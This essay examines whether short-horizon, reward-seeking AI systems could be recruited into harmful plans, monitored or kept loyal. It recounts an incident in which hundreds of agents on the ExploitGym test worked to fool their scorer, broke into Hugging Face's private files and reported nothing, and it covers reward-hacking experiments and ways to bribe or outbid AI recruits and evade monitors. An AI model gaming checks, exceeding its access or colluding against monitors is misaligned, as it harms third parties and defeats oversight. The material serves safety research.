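Developers can use reward-seekers as monitors. A monitor that cares only about its own score has no obvious reason to protect the instance it is watching, even if both run on the same model. If it hides misbehaviour and the developers later score that case, it gets a low score and nothing in return. Redwood Research regards this as a crucial difference between reward-seekers and schemers, which might cover for one another because they want the same future.

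The protection has several gaps, however. The monitor will report an attack only if it expects a reward for doing so, and it may not expect one if people couldn't recognise the attack even after careful inspection. The recruiter might also persuade the monitor that a takeover is coming and that it will be rewarded for staying silent. Some systems may want to stay in use rather than score well, and they might hide another instance's misbehaviour for fear that the developers would withdraw the whole model. Mallen thinks sufficiently capable selfish instances would find a way to work together, even though cooperation is difficult for them.

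A reward-seeker that recruits help by starting an extra copy of itself outside the developers' view may be unable to rely on that copy. The copy would probably conclude that nobody will score it, and so would have no clear reason to help the original. Mallen notes this problem but thinks the original might find a way around it, or that the copy might help anyway out of habit.

### The Hugging Face incident

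In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents joined an unauthorised effort while taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can break into a program through a particular weakness. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and intended to keep them isolated from one another. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs can't be broken into in the required way, so many agents had an impossible task.

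On 8 July, one of these agents posted a request for help on an internal system the agents used to install software. Others found it, and within three hours 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the most detailed account of what followed. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research. They estimate that by 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had taken part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Around 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

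The agents mainly wanted to pass their test. They had worked out the right answers within hours, but believed that an automated scorer would read the record of their work and reject any answer obtained by cheating. They spent much of their joint effort looking for a way to fool this scorer. OpenAI wasn't running such a check, so they could have passed by submitting the answers they had.

The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this search. Only about 20% of the agents on the board were involved until one of them showed that it could read private files on Hugging Face. Others then joined within hours. Of 533 agents already active on the board, over 90% eventually took part, though some may have done so only briefly.

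Wijk and colleagues had AI systems classify the apparent reasons of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several:

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
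| An assignment or division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The investigators didn't have time to check these classifications in detail. They conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mostly to learn about the scorer. OpenAI's *Incident Technical Report* (2026) puts more weight on the search for solutions. On either account, the agents expected the attack to help with their own tasks. Since only a quarter of the sample appeared to be acting on an assignment or a division of labour, more agents may have joined because they heard about a promising discovery than because another agent asked them to.

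### Agents that recruited other agents

Some agents recruited others directly. About ten hours after the board began, a newcomer found that it had the same task as the agent that started it, but a much larger remaining work budget. The older agent handed over its notes. The newcomer then organised hundreds of agents and sent about 10% of all the assignments on the board while it was active. Of 30 agents the investigators sampled at random, 9 had at some point received work that originated with the newcomer.

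It also appointed recruiters. They looked for agents that had nearly used up their budgets and asked them to run experiments that would probably ruin their own tasks but give the others useful information. One agent agreed, then tried to put it off for two hours. Another told the reluctant agent that it had already spoiled its chance of a good score, that the results could save hundreds of others, and that it should keep its promise. The reluctant agent concluded in its reasoning that it should go ahead, but the investigators couldn't confirm that it did.

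This resembles working out the smallest immediate reward that would recruit an agent. An agent with no chance of a good score loses nothing by giving up its task, so a very small reward should be enough. But the recruiters offered these agents no reward. An agent that wanted only its own score would have had no reason to accept, unless it thought the experiment might rescue its task. Several volunteers said in their reasoning that the results would help others and not themselves.

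At least one agent put its own task ahead of the group. It had invented a way to gather information about the scorer and prepared to try an ambitious version of it, but called the experiment off minutes before it finished because it estimated that the risk to its own task was greater than the likely benefit. The investigators also found a few explicit trades, in which one agent offered a service on condition that the other did the same in return. These made up a very small share of the messages. The investigators noticed little free-riding, even though agents could have used the shared results without contributing.

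The agents also failed to report one another. A search of about 1,300 records found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human or reporting the activity elsewhere, and none did. According to an AI analysis, some thought reporting wasn't their job, some saw no easy way to do it, and others treated the message board as the proper authority.

This is at most weak evidence against the idea that selfish instances will inform on each other. Nothing suggests that the agents expected a reward for reporting, and many wanted the attack to succeed because a general way to fool the scorer would have helped them all. They were more like teammates than like Mallen's instances, which have nothing to gain from one another's success. A few agents objected to parts of the attack. One recognised it as malicious and stayed out, and another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset.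 The agent that had proposed the email accepted the veto.

### Did the agents behave like myopic recruits?

The incident shows that many AI agents can join an unauthorised project within hours, and that some will give up their own chance of success when others ask. It doesn't show a patient actor recruiting myopic systems. The investigators describe no agent that had an aim beyond the tests or promised others a reward after a takeover. The main coordinator wanted to pass the same kind of test as the other agents.

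No one established that the agents were myopic, either. Some worked for days and prepared for events well ahead, and those that sacrificed their own tasks weren't simply maximising their own scores. Their willingness to join may have come from training in teamwork. OpenAI intends to keep its agents apart in most settings, but it lets models delegate work to other agents in some fraction of samples. CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news outlet, quotes OpenAI as saying it trained the research model to advance persistence and collaboration among agents. A model with that training might treat a message from another agent as an instruction, whether or not it cared about the distant future.

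OpenAI also trained the research model after earlier agents had set up an unauthorised message board. In May, for example, an agent that couldn't find a file left a note asking others to upload it. OpenAI attributes the July incident to a combination of impossible tasks, persistence, and messages that led other agents away from their goals. After the incident, OpenAI tested how often a model tried to break into the surrounding systems during ExploitGym. The rate could be more than 100 times lower when the model ran with the instructions and software that OpenAI uses for ChatGPT. So a high rate of joining in this one setting is weak evidence of how often agents would join elsewhere.

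The evidence on whether aims spread is mixed, but practices certainly did. On 9 July, one agent created a personal mailbox on the message board, but nobody used it. About five hours later, another agent seems to have had the same idea independently. Other agents later created mailboxes, and at least one explicitly copied the idea after looking at another agent's. After 13 July, a new group of agents found the board and adopted its system for proving who had written a message.

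The agents' work could also outlast them. OpenAI reports that on 19 July, agents running a different research model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access to the internal software system. Such leftover material would be very useful to a patient recruiter, because no single instance would have to last as long as the plan.

But an agent benefits from copying a mailbox or a working way into a system, while adopting a long-range aim may bring it no benefit in the current episode. Such an aim would have to spread by persuading agents or changing what they want. The events of July don't show that happening. The attack lost momentum early on 12 July, when many agents' runs ended at the same moment, including those of all eleven agents that the AI analysis had ranked as the attack's most important coordinators.

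The investigators' account has limits too. They had six days at OpenAI's offices and over a thousand records, many of them millions of tokens long, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol for much of the reading. It made errors that they took some time to notice, and it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose record it was reading. They couldn't rule out that it had misled them, which is a particular problem when investigating whether AI agents cover for one another.

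### Testing for the effect of a short horizon

Neither the incident nor Shen and colleagues' experiment with consultancy teams varied how far ahead the agents looked, so neither shows whether a short horizon makes agents easier to enlist.

Researchers could study that question by training two versions of one model, one to care about its score on the current task and the other to care about its total score over a long series of tasks. Another agent would then ask each version for help with a project that harmed its later scores. If the myopic version agreed more often, and for smaller rewards, that would support the recruitment argument. The researchers would also need a group that received a request but no offer, since hundreds of agents joined the attack on Hugging Face for no reward.

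Researchers could then vary when the promised reward arrived and whether the agents could earn points by reporting the recruiter. If an agent accepts immediate points but ignores a promise of points next month, it is behaving as a myopic system should. One that helps equally often in every condition is probably obeying the request or inclined to cooperate, and its time horizon may have little effect on its choice.

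Mallen, of Redwood Research, proposes a related test for the spread of ambitious aims. In the usual test of a company's controls, people try to cause harm while choosing everything the AI system does. In Mallen's version, they would control only a small and perhaps random share of its actions, and would have to cause a failure somewhere else, for example by winning over other instances. He expects monitors to do much better in this test, because the attackers wouldn't necessarily control the monitor too.

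He also recommends limiting the channels through which instances can exchange messages that people can't read, using monitors that keep no memory from one check to the next, and testing the system's aims throughout its use. He suggests giving selfish instances smaller tasks, so that an ambitious scheme is less likely to be the best way to score well. Smaller tasks would make an instance less likely to develop a long-range aim, but they would also divide the work into short pieces that suit an outside planner who already has such an aim.

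## Whether a myopic recruit can be relied on

Myopic systems may leave a recruiter's plan as easily as they joined it. In the earlier example, a system gives up its ordinary task for any reward over 2 points. If the recruiter offers 3, the system is only 1 point better off, so anyone who adds slightly more than 1 point to the ordinary task can win it back. The recruiter can't keep the system by promising a bonus next year or threatening punishment next month, because both lie beyond the system's horizon.

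A myopic recruit won't keep a secret for long either. Suppose it did its part last week and an investigator now offers it 1 point to describe the work. It has already received its reward and doesn't care whether the plan collapses next month, so it talks. To keep it quiet, the recruiter has to beat the investigator's offer when the question comes. If the recruiter can't predict when that will be, it has to reward silence in every round. Giving 50 recruits a point each per round for 1,000 rounds takes 50,000 points, while the investigator needs to offer 1 point only once.

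Redwood Research suggests that developers use this weakness in "honest tests", which reward a system for revealing evidence of its own dangerous motives. A system that doesn't mind being withdrawn from service has little reason to hide such evidence. But if developers withdraw every system that confesses, they may select for equally dangerous systems that don't. A recruit also has to know something worth revealing. One that has seen only a single routine task can reveal little to an investigator, so a recruiter who hides the plan's purpose has less to fear from disloyalty.

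### Paying before or after the work

If the recruiter gives the system the 3 points in advance, the system keeps them whatever it does next. It would lose 2 points by carrying out the act, so it goes back to its ordinary task. If the recruiter gives the points afterwards, the recruiter can cheat instead. The system will then do the work only if it estimates that the chance of getting the 3 points is above two-thirds.

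The reward therefore has to arrive after the work but within the system's horizon, and the system has to expect it. An automatic scoring rule that the system can inspect might be enough. Without one, the recruiter needs a reputation for rewarding the systems it recruits.

A patient recruiter has good reason to build a reputation for paying. Suppose it wants one act completed every round indefinitely, and each act is worth 10 points to it and requires a payment of 3. Refusing to pay saves 3 points once, but if later recruits hear about it and stay away, the recruiter loses a profit of 7 points in every round that follows. With a discount factor of 0.99, those lost profits are worth 693 points today. Paying is the better choice at any discount factor above 0.3. This holds even if the recruits don't care about the future at all, as long as they know whether the recruiter paid earlier recruits.

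In *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, Fudenberg and Levine (1989) analysed a long-run player who faces a series of opponents, each of whom plays only once but sees everything that happened before. According to Manea's lecture notes, *Reputation*, the opponents can also be replaced by a single very impatient player. The model therefore fits both a series of separate sessions and one myopic system.

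In this case, the long-run player would like to commit to always paying. Fudenberg and Levine proved that if the opponents see some chance, however small, that the player really is committed to this policy, a sufficiently patient player gets at least almost as much as a committed one would. This holds in every Nash equilibrium, meaning every outcome in which nobody could gain by changing only their own strategy. Without that chance, according to Manea's notes, a wide range of outcomes is possible, including some that are much worse for the patient player.

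The result depends on how recruits learn from payments. Suppose they initially think there is a 1% chance that the recruiter always pays. Whenever they think payment is at most two-thirds likely and the recruiter pays anyway, Bayes' rule multiplies that probability by at least 1.5. Eleven such payments raise it from 1% to at least 86%, which is more than the recruits need to trust the recruiter. A recruiter who always pays can therefore face distrust in at most eleven rounds.

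However, this calculation assumes that the recruits see in every round whether the recruiter chose to pay. When payment comes after the work, a recruit that refuses to work leaves the recruiter with nothing to pay for, so later recruits can't tell from that round whether the recruiter is honest or a cheat. Fudenberg and Levine say that their result needs modifying for this reason when the players don't move simultaneously.

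The recruiter can get round the problem by starting with very easy jobs. If the system loses 0.01 points by doing a job and the promised reward is 3 points, even a 1% chance of the reward is worth 0.03 points, so the system accepts. The recruiter then gives the reward, and later recruits can check its record.

Developers can try to keep the record of a recruiter's past payments from reaching myopic sessions. A new session has no information about earlier payments unless it reads about them, and it may be unable to tell a true history from a forged one. If developers control what sessions can read, an honest recruiter may have to earn trust again in each session. Developers also plan for the long term and have reputations of their own. Redwood Research expects that AI systems will increasingly learn from experience during use, and that developers who lie to these systems about rewards will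 lose their trust.

### Pay that the employer holds back

Employers can make patient workers more loyal by owing them money. The economists Gary Becker and George Stigler proposed in 1974 that law enforcers post a bond when they start work and get it back at retirement if they have stayed honest. In 1979 Edward Lazear explained that firms might pay workers less than they produce early in their careers and more than they produce later because workers who could lose the later pay have a reason not to shirk.

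A recruiter could do the same with a far-sighted AI system by holding back 1 point a round for 50 rounds and giving it the total at the end. After 40 rounds, the system would lose 40 points by leaving. With a discount factor of 0.99, 40 points due ten rounds later are worth about 36 points to it now, so a rival has to offer at least that much extra to win it over. The delayed points are worth nothing to a myopic system, so a rival only has to offer more than the recruiter gives it in the current round.

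As with other promises of late reward, the far-sighted system has to trust a recruiter that may have little reason to deliver the reward once the work is done.

Redwood Research describes a partial substitute, in which developers reward a system now according to a forecast of how its work will turn out. They can link a series of short-term forecasts, each predicting the next, until the last one predicts the real outcome. But as with the step-by-step scores described earlier, a myopic system would still leave for a better offer, because the developers owe it no further reward once it has its score.

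Patience can also make an agent easier to motivate when there is no deferred pay. Eliaz and Spiegler (2021), in *Anabolic Persuasion*, modelled a trainer who wants to build up a person's muscles. The trainer decides how hard the exercise is in each period, subject to an average difficulty of μ. The body can gain or lose only one unit of muscle per period. Each unit costs c to maintain, where c is between 0 and 1, and each unit by which muscle falls short of the exercise costs 1. The trainer tries to make the lowest long-run level of muscle as high as possible:

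highest guaranteed level for a myopic body = 2μ − 1

highest guaranteed level for a very patient body = μ/c − 1

If μ is 4, the myopic body can reach 7, whatever the maintenance cost c. The patient body can reach 15 if c is 0.25, but only 4 if c is 0.8. Patience gives the trainer a better result only when c is below 0.5.

The difference arises because a myopic body loses muscle in every rest period, while a patient one keeps muscle that is easy enough to maintain, in case the next session is hard. The trainer can therefore use fewer but harder sessions with a patient body. Their timing has to be unpredictable, because a patient body that could predict the schedule would shed muscle and rebuild it in time.

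Eliaz and Spiegler suggest that their agent could also represent an army or emergency service that has to stay prepared. A recruiter who wanted an AI system on standby for months might find a patient one easier to keep ready. But the model includes no rival employer and no opportunity for betrayal, so it is evidence about readiness but not about loyalty. The model also has cases where the myopic agent is the better one to train.

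### Bribing a different official every time

Laboratory experiments on bribery test more directly what happens when two parties will not deal with each other again. *Staff Rotation* (Abbink, 1999), a working paper published as a journal article in 2004, examined a German government policy of moving officials between posts to prevent corruption.

Students at the University of Bonn played 30 rounds of a bribery game as firms or officials, with instructions that didn't mention bribery. In each round, a firm could offer an official up to 9 talers, the experiment's currency, and the official received three times any amount they accepted. The official then chose between an honest option, which gave each of the two players 36 talers, and a corrupt one, which gave the firm 56 and the official 30. The corrupt option also took 3 talers from each of the 16 other players. Each accepted bribe carried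 a 0.3% chance that both players would lose all their earnings and have to stop playing.

The bribe came first, so an official who cared only about the current round would keep it and choose honestly. Abbink paired the players at random in every round and compared them with players from an earlier experiment who had kept the same partner throughout:

| | Same partner | New partner each round |
|---|---|---|
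| Average bribe offered, in talers | 2.93 | 1.65 |
| Rounds in which the official chose corruptly | 43.3% | 14.3% |
| How much more firms offered after a corrupt choice than after an honest one, in talers | 3.43 | 1.20 |

Rotation cut the average offer by 43.7% and corrupt choices by 67%. Officials were also less likely to return the favour after receiving an offer. In the fixed pairs, firms could reward a helpful official in the next round, and the last row of the table suggests that they did.

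Rotation differs from myopia because the officials still wanted to earn as much as possible over all 30 rounds. But rotation broke the link between helping a firm now and getting a bribe from it later, and a myopic system ignores that link even when it exists.

People also kept some of these bargains with strangers. A strictly myopic system that received its benefit first would never keep its side of a bargain if doing so left it at all worse off, so the students were probably more reliable recruits than such a system would be. A language model might behave more like the students, because it has learned from human writing and could return a favour out of habit.

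Fisar, Krčál and colleagues (2020), in *Committed to Reciprocate on a Bribe or Blow the Whistle*, tested rotation in a bribery experiment where officials who took a bribe were committed to returning the favour. Rotation didn't change the proportion of firms that offered bribes, but officials accepted fewer of them and made fewer harmful decisions. So rotation may help even against recruits that keep their agreements.

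Abbink didn't model the costs of rotation, such as training officials for new jobs. A developer can replace an AI session much more cheaply, though the new session may lose useful knowledge of the work. Rotation would do less to stop a recruiter who rewards recruits afterwards and has a visible record of doing so. Fudenberg and Levine's short-run players could see all earlier play, but Abbink's players didn't know what happened in other pairs.

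A bigger obstacle to applying these results is the gap between what language models prefer and what they will work for. *Do LLMs Have Desires?* reports that none of seven models wrote reliably better when success would bring about an outcome it had said it preferred, even saving 1,000 human lives. Telling the models to try harder did improve their writing, and they wrote somewhat worse when success would fund something harmful.

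These models might be more loyal than a reward-seeker, because a rival can't draw them away from their instructions by offering an outcome they won't work for. But they might instead follow whoever gave them the latest instruction. The experiment measured the quality of essays and similar writing, so it doesn't settle whether a model would switch to a rival's instructions.

### Plans that need everyone and plans that need only one

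How much disloyalty hurts a recruiter depends on the plan. Suppose a plan needs 50 recruits and each stays loyal with probability 0.98. If their choices are independent, all 50 stay loyal with probability 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%.

Now suppose the recruiter needs only one system to copy a secret file, and approaches 50 that each refuse with probability 0.98. The probability that all of them refuse is also about 36%, so the recruiter has about a 64% chance of getting the file. Each system is very reliable in both cases, but not reliable enough for the recruiter in the first or the developer in the second.

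If the first plan has enough spare recruits to still work after losing any two of the 50, its chance of success rises from 36% to about 92%. But spares only help when recruits stop working. A single disloyal recruit that reveals the plan may be enough to end it, and adding spares makes a leak more likely.

Reporting can also ruin the second plan. Suppose each system that refuses has a 5% chance of alerting the developer, who then stops the recruiter. If the recruiter approaches the systems one at a time, the chance that one agrees before any alerts the developer falls from 64% to about 28%.

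But copies of one model may not choose independently. In the extreme case, all 50 copies always act alike, so the plan that needs every recruit succeeds 98% of the time and the search for a single helper succeeds only 2% of the time. A developer who runs 50 copies of one model is therefore better protected against a recruiter who needs only one helper, but has less reason to expect a large conspiracy to fail.

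The length of a plan also matters, because the unreliability of myopic recruits protects much better against long conspiracies than against short acts of sabotage or theft. A recruit that copies a file in ten minutes has finished before a rival can make it an offer, and if it becomes disloyal afterward, that may be too late to undo the damage. A plan to influence a ministry for ten years gives rivals thousands of opportunities to make an offer.

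### Outbidding the recruiter

The same difference affects a bidding contest between a recruiter and a developer. Suppose the recruiter has 500 points to offer. If the plan needs all 50 systems, the recruiter can offer them an average of 10 points each. A developer could offer one system 11 points on top of its ordinary reward and whatever it would lose by switching, but this is certain to break the plan only if the recruiter can't reallocate points to match. If any one system is enough, the recruiter can offer all 500 points to whichever it chooses. A developer who doesn't know which system that will be has to promise each of them more than 500 points for refusing, or over 25,000 in total.

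The developer also has to make its offer in advance, because it won't know when the recruiter is making one. It could promise a standing bonus to any system that reports a recruitment attempt. But a myopic system would then have a reason to invent attempts, so the developer would need to check the reports before paying.

If awarding points takes almost no effort, the two sides can keep outbidding each other unless the system's preference for more points has a limit.

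### Giving the system what it wants in advance

Satiation, mentioned earlier as a defence, works only if the system's wants have a limit. Suppose a system cares about its score only up to 1, and expects 0.4 for honest work on a hard task. An outsider who promises it a score of 1 will win it over if it thinks the promise is more than 40% likely to be genuine. If the developers guarantee the system 0.99 unless they catch it undermining them, and it fully believes this guarantee, the outsider will win it over only if it thinks the outsider's promise is more than 99% likely to be genuine.

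The guarantee works only to the extent that the system trusts it. If the system thinks there is a 60% chance that the developers will keep their word, and expects nothing if they don't, the outsider needs only about 59%.

Redwood Research sees other benefits. A system with a guaranteed score has less to gain from cheating on its work, and any genuine wish to help would have more influence over what it does. It may also be more willing to reveal what it wants. If the system just wants a high score, the developers give up almost nothing by guaranteeing one, and they can hold back a small part of the score as a bonus for good work.

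The same essay describes serious drawbacks to satiation. A system might stop trying hard once its score is safe. It might also have a second, more ambitious aim, which would determine its behavior once its wish for a good score was satisfied. Redwood Research thinks satiation would probably be a bad idea for a system that was 90% reward-seeker and 10% long-term power-seeker, because the system could end up acting almost entirely like a power-seeker. Redwood Research also doesn't expect satiation to restrain systems that are vastly more powerful than people.

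Satiation also protects against bribes better than against threats. A system guaranteed a score of 0.99 has little to gain from an outsider but a lot to lose. If the outsider could credibly threaten to reduce that score to zero within the system's horizon, the guarantee would make the threat more effective.

Some systems may have no single desire that developers can satisfy, so Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation* proposes deliberately giving a model one. A spillway is a channel that carries excess water safely past a dam. Developers would train the model to want a good score on its current task, to believe what they tell it about scoring, and to ignore rewards from anyone else. If flawed training rewarded cheating, it would ideally strengthen this limited desire rather than a more dangerous one. When the model was in use,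 developers would try to satisfy the desire by telling the model that its score was already at the maximum.

*Early-stage empirical work on “spillway motivations”* tested the idea on Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers first trained it on documents about a fictional assistant that wanted a score of 1 and nothing higher. They then trained it on 200 examples of that assistant cheating because it hadn't yet got its score. Finally, they trained it on programming problems that each had one faulty test. A correct program would fail that test, so the model could earn reward only by cheating, for instance by writing the expected answers into its code.

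During this last stage, the researchers told the model in its instructions that its desire for a score was unsatisfied. When they gave it new problems and told it that the desire was satisfied, it cheated about 10% of the time. Without the 200 examples, it cheated about 100% of the time, even when told that the desire was satisfied.

The researchers also tried telling the model to cheat during training, hoping it wouldn't learn to cheat unasked. After training with the best general instruction, it cheated about 50% of the time. After training with an instruction that described the exact method of cheating, it cheated about 0% of the time. These versions had none of the preparatory training, so comparing them with versions that had it isn't fair.

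It isn't clear that satisfying a desire caused the improvement. Commenters on the post pointed out that the model might have learned to cheat under one set of instructions and not carried the habit over to another. They suggested using two sets of instructions that differ by only a few words. The model also cheated on easy problems with correct tests, where an honest answer would have earned full marks, so it hadn't learned quite the desire the researchers intended.

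The experiment doesn't measure resistance to recruitment, because nobody offered the model a reward for changing sides. The defence also has the same weakness as a trusted section of the prompt, since an outsider who could edit the model's instructions could tell it that it was once again unsatisfied.

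## Whether the danger moves to whoever directs the system

A myopic AI system can do harm for its own ends, for example by faking a test result to get a better score, or it can do harm for someone else. The claim that myopia moves the danger to whoever directs the system means the first risk falls and the second rises. Whether that is true depends on what kind of system people would have built instead.

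### Four kinds of system

| System | Long schemes of its own | Harmful plans for a director | What the director has to supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | None, if it really is myopic | Helps if the immediate price is met | The aim, and judgement about the whole plan |
| Far-sighted and obedient | None, if it really is obedient | Helps the person it obeys | The aim |
| Far-sighted with its own aims | Likely if it expects them to work | Helps if the plan suits it, and may turn on the director later | An offer, or an interest in common |
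| Far-sighted, refuses harmful plans | None, if the training worked | Refuses the ones it recognises | A convincing false account |

A myopic system poses less risk of pursuing its own long-term aims than a far-sighted one, which is why researchers proposed it. The risk that someone will use the system for harmful plans may rise, since that person no longer has to worry that it has long-term plans of its own.

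Comparing a myopic system with an obedient one is harder. In *Machines of Faithful Obedience* (2025), Barak writes that he believes people can build AI systems that follow the words and intent of their instructions and report faithfully on what they do, but that even this wouldn't guarantee a good outcome. Someone could tell a far-sighted system of this kind to gain control of a ministry within ten years, and it would choose the steps, notice when one failed and change course. With a myopic system, that person would have to judge the plan, ask for each piece of work and keep going for ten years. Harmful long-range plans are therefore somewhat harder to carry out with a myopic system than with an obedient one. But an obedient system obeys someone in particular, while a myopic reward-seeker might work for anyone who can affect its score, so more people could try to direct it, even if fewer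 could do so well.

Choosing a myopic system clearly loses a safeguard only if the alternative system would have refused to help with a harmful plan. Developers can also train a myopic system to refuse certain requests, which makes the difference smaller, but it would have no reason of its own to watch for harmful plans that the training didn't cover.

Developers may not know which far-sighted system they have, because one with hidden aims could refuse harmful requests to look trustworthy. Suppose they think there is a 90% chance that their system is a sincere refuser, which would never cause a disaster, and a 10% chance that it has hidden aims and would certainly cause one. A myopic replacement is then safer if the chance that a director uses it to cause a similar disaster is below 10%. If better tests raised the developers' confidence to 99%, that chance would have to be below 1% for the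 replacement to be safer. The case for myopia therefore weakens as developers get better at checking a system's aims.

### Human planners with short-term tools

Barak and Edelman address the first risk. They expect people to use AI for warfare and manipulation, but set this aside to ask whether an AI system could take control from humanity. They argue that such a system would have to defeat people who had powerful short-term AI of their own. They imagine two competing firms, one led by a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers, and the other run entirely by AI.

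They use "short-term goal" to mean something like choosing shares to get the best return next week. Maximising a company's value over the next decade is a long-term goal. They say that AI could take control only if systems with long-term goals were far more useful than other systems in several important fields, so that a country or company without those systems would fall badly behind.

Barak and Edelman doubt this partly because even the best forecasters find the distant future harder to predict. A detailed weather model easily beats a simple rule over a few days, but its advantage shrinks as the forecast gets longer. They expect extra intelligence to bring similarly small gains in planning a company's next decade. They also cite scores from the Swedish army's entrance examinations. Men who went on to run companies with at least 250 employees had scored about 0.85 standard deviations above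 average, while future doctors had scored about 1.2 above. If processing information quickly were the key to leadership, they would expect leaders to come from the top 0.1%, or about 3 standard deviations above average.

Some commenters on the essay drew a different lesson from the Swedish figures. One argued that chief executives' high pay and above-average intelligence suggested that their ability mattered to their firms. (In the Swedish data, the heads of those larger companies earned about three times as much as doctors.) Another cited a study of the same data, which found that more able executives ran larger companies and earned more, although the effect wasn't especially large.

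Barak and Edelman also distinguish an AI adviser from an AI chief executive. An adviser might suggest selling a product at a loss and explain that this would increase market share, and managers could check that explanation. An AI chief executive might have a strategy that can't be explained briefly and would work only if the company followed it for years. They doubt that a board would accept such a strategy on trust, or that strategies this elaborate work well in an unpredictable world. They also point out that checking an idea is usually easier than discovering it. For example, undergraduates can learn quantum mechanics, which took thousands of years to discover.

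These arguments are more reassuring about AI systems with their own long-term aims than about whoever directs a myopic system, and it is hard to be fully reassured about both. If long-range planning needs only ordinary ability, a malicious person can do the planning and use a myopic system for the rest. If it needs rare ability, most malicious people will get little out of a myopic system, but a far-sighted AI with that ability would be a more serious opponent.

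Chess gives a reason to doubt that a human planner will always improve on a program working alone. According to Barak and Edelman, teams of a person and a program consistently beat programs alone in the 1990s and 2000s. They know of no major tournament for such teams since the program AlphaZero appeared, and they presume the human player had become superfluous. They think strategy in business or politics is different because it is far less predictable than chess.

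### How short-term systems could become long-term ones

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano replied that developers who want only short-term work might still end up with systems that have long-term goals. Suppose a company trains an AI system to write software. The company could reward code that reviewers approve of, or it could run the code and reward good results. Results are very informative, especially when the code is too complicated for reviewers to judge. But rewarding good results also encourages the system to hide problems, for instance by altering logs or faking user reports.

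The company might discover the tampering months later and use the incidents as training examples of what not to do. The system could then learn to stop tampering. But it could instead learn to tamper only when it predicts that no one will ever find out, in which case the company's attempt to correct a short-term goal would have given the system a long-term one.

Selection among systems could have the same effect. Christiano imagined that 95% of systems had short-term goals and 5% had long-term goals. The short-term systems would tamper at every immediate chance and get caught, while the long-term ones would wait. If each round of checks removed 80% of the short-term systems and 10% of the long-term ones, slightly more than half of the remaining systems would have long-term goals after two rounds, and about 83% would after three.

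In 2022, he guessed that there was a 40% chance of tampering becoming a significant problem if developers kept using roughly the same techniques. He gave about a 25% chance of a serious problem that simple measures couldn't fix, in which a system acquires a long-term goal by chance and hides it by performing well in training. Almost any long-term goal gives a system a reason to perform well in training, so good performance can't rule such goals out.

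Edelman answered that companies would have to ignore the problem Christiano was describing. He thought using a badly behaved AI system was more like employing a dishonest worker or keeping shoddy accounts, which firms already spend money to avoid, than like emitting carbon dioxide, which mostly harms others. He also argued that hidden long-term goals would have to appear in almost every powerful system to defeat the essay's argument, since people could otherwise rely on the systems without them. Christiano agreed that this would help, but said people might be unable to tell which systems had such goals.

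Another commenter expected companies to train away whatever misbehaviour they could see, without finding its cause, and compared this to the overuse of antibiotics. Each company would solve its immediate problem while making a larger one worse for everybody.

Competition could also lengthen horizons. Another comment suggested that almost everyone might adopt long-term systems if they had even a modest advantage, equivalent to perhaps 50% more computing power. Barak replied that training becomes harder and more expensive as the horizon grows, so the most economical systems might plan over a much shorter period than a takeover would require.

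If the critics are right, a director who starts with a myopic system may later have one with plans of its own. A malicious director has particular reason to worry, because they can't easily ask outsiders to test the systems that carry out a secret scheme.

### Whether short-term goals are easy to state

Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, questioned whether people using short-term AI would be as capable as the essay assumes. She gave the example of a cyberwar between such people and a long-term AI system. Every important step might be a short task, but someone would still have to say exactly what the tools should achieve, and it isn't obvious how to define "to prevent from hacking".

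Barak answered that hacking is unusually well defined, since people already catalogue and score security flaws and can test whether an attack works. Kosoy agreed that hacking was a bad example but thought her point still held. A mathematical proof that a program is secure doesn't help if the attacker exploits a hardware fault that the proof didn't cover. The problem is worse outside software, because nobody can prove that a laboratory's defences against a biological accident are complete.

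This difficulty probably favours people who direct AI systems to cause harm over those trying to prevent it. An attacker can ask a tool to obtain one particular file and check whether it has done so, whereas a defender has to describe every way in which someone might obtain any file. Barak expects both sides to continue their present contest with better tools, and doesn't think the balance between them has to shift.

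Kosoy also thought the comparison with weather was misleading. Weather forecasts drift back towards an average, but resources and technology can keep accumulating for a long time. A planner can aim for more of both and work backwards to decide what to do today, without predicting every event on the way. Barak replied that simple rules would capture most of what was predictable over such periods, so a cleverer planner would gain little. His reply doesn't rule out a planner gaining by applying the same simple rules faster than everyone else.

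### What has changed since 2022

When Barak and Edelman wrote their essay, reinforcement learning had rarely succeeded outside games and other simple settings. They expected this to continue, partly because long tasks give little feedback. If a system gets a reward only at the end, and each step has a 10% chance of leading to a dead end, about 35% of ten-step attempts reach the end but only 0.003% of hundred-step attempts do. They concluded that developers would train at least some powerful systems on short-term objectives.

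The essay's picture of AI is now outdated on this point. Reinforcement learning has since become a normal way to train language models, and rewards for intermediate steps can make long tasks easier to learn. Some of the agents in the Hugging Face incident worked for days, far longer than it takes to predict a word or write a single piece of code.

Its claim about strategy has held up better, though nobody has really tested it. The same agents were persistent and often skilful, but wasted much of their effort on a check that didn't exist, a kind of mistake people make too. In the GTG-1002 espionage campaign, people still made the main decisions. A few days is also far less than the years Barak and Edelman had in mind, so Barak's prediction that economical systems would have horizons too short for a takeover could still be right. Settling the matter would require running something like their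 two firms against each other for several years.

### A weakness that opponents can use

Holtman regards myopia as useful in an all-out fight with an AI system because the system's human opponents could exploit it. Suppose the system plans 24 hours ahead and runs on a generator with enough fuel for a week. Its opponents block the fuel deliveries. For six days, the system does nothing because the shortage lies beyond its horizon. By the time it starts to look for fuel, it may be too late to get any.

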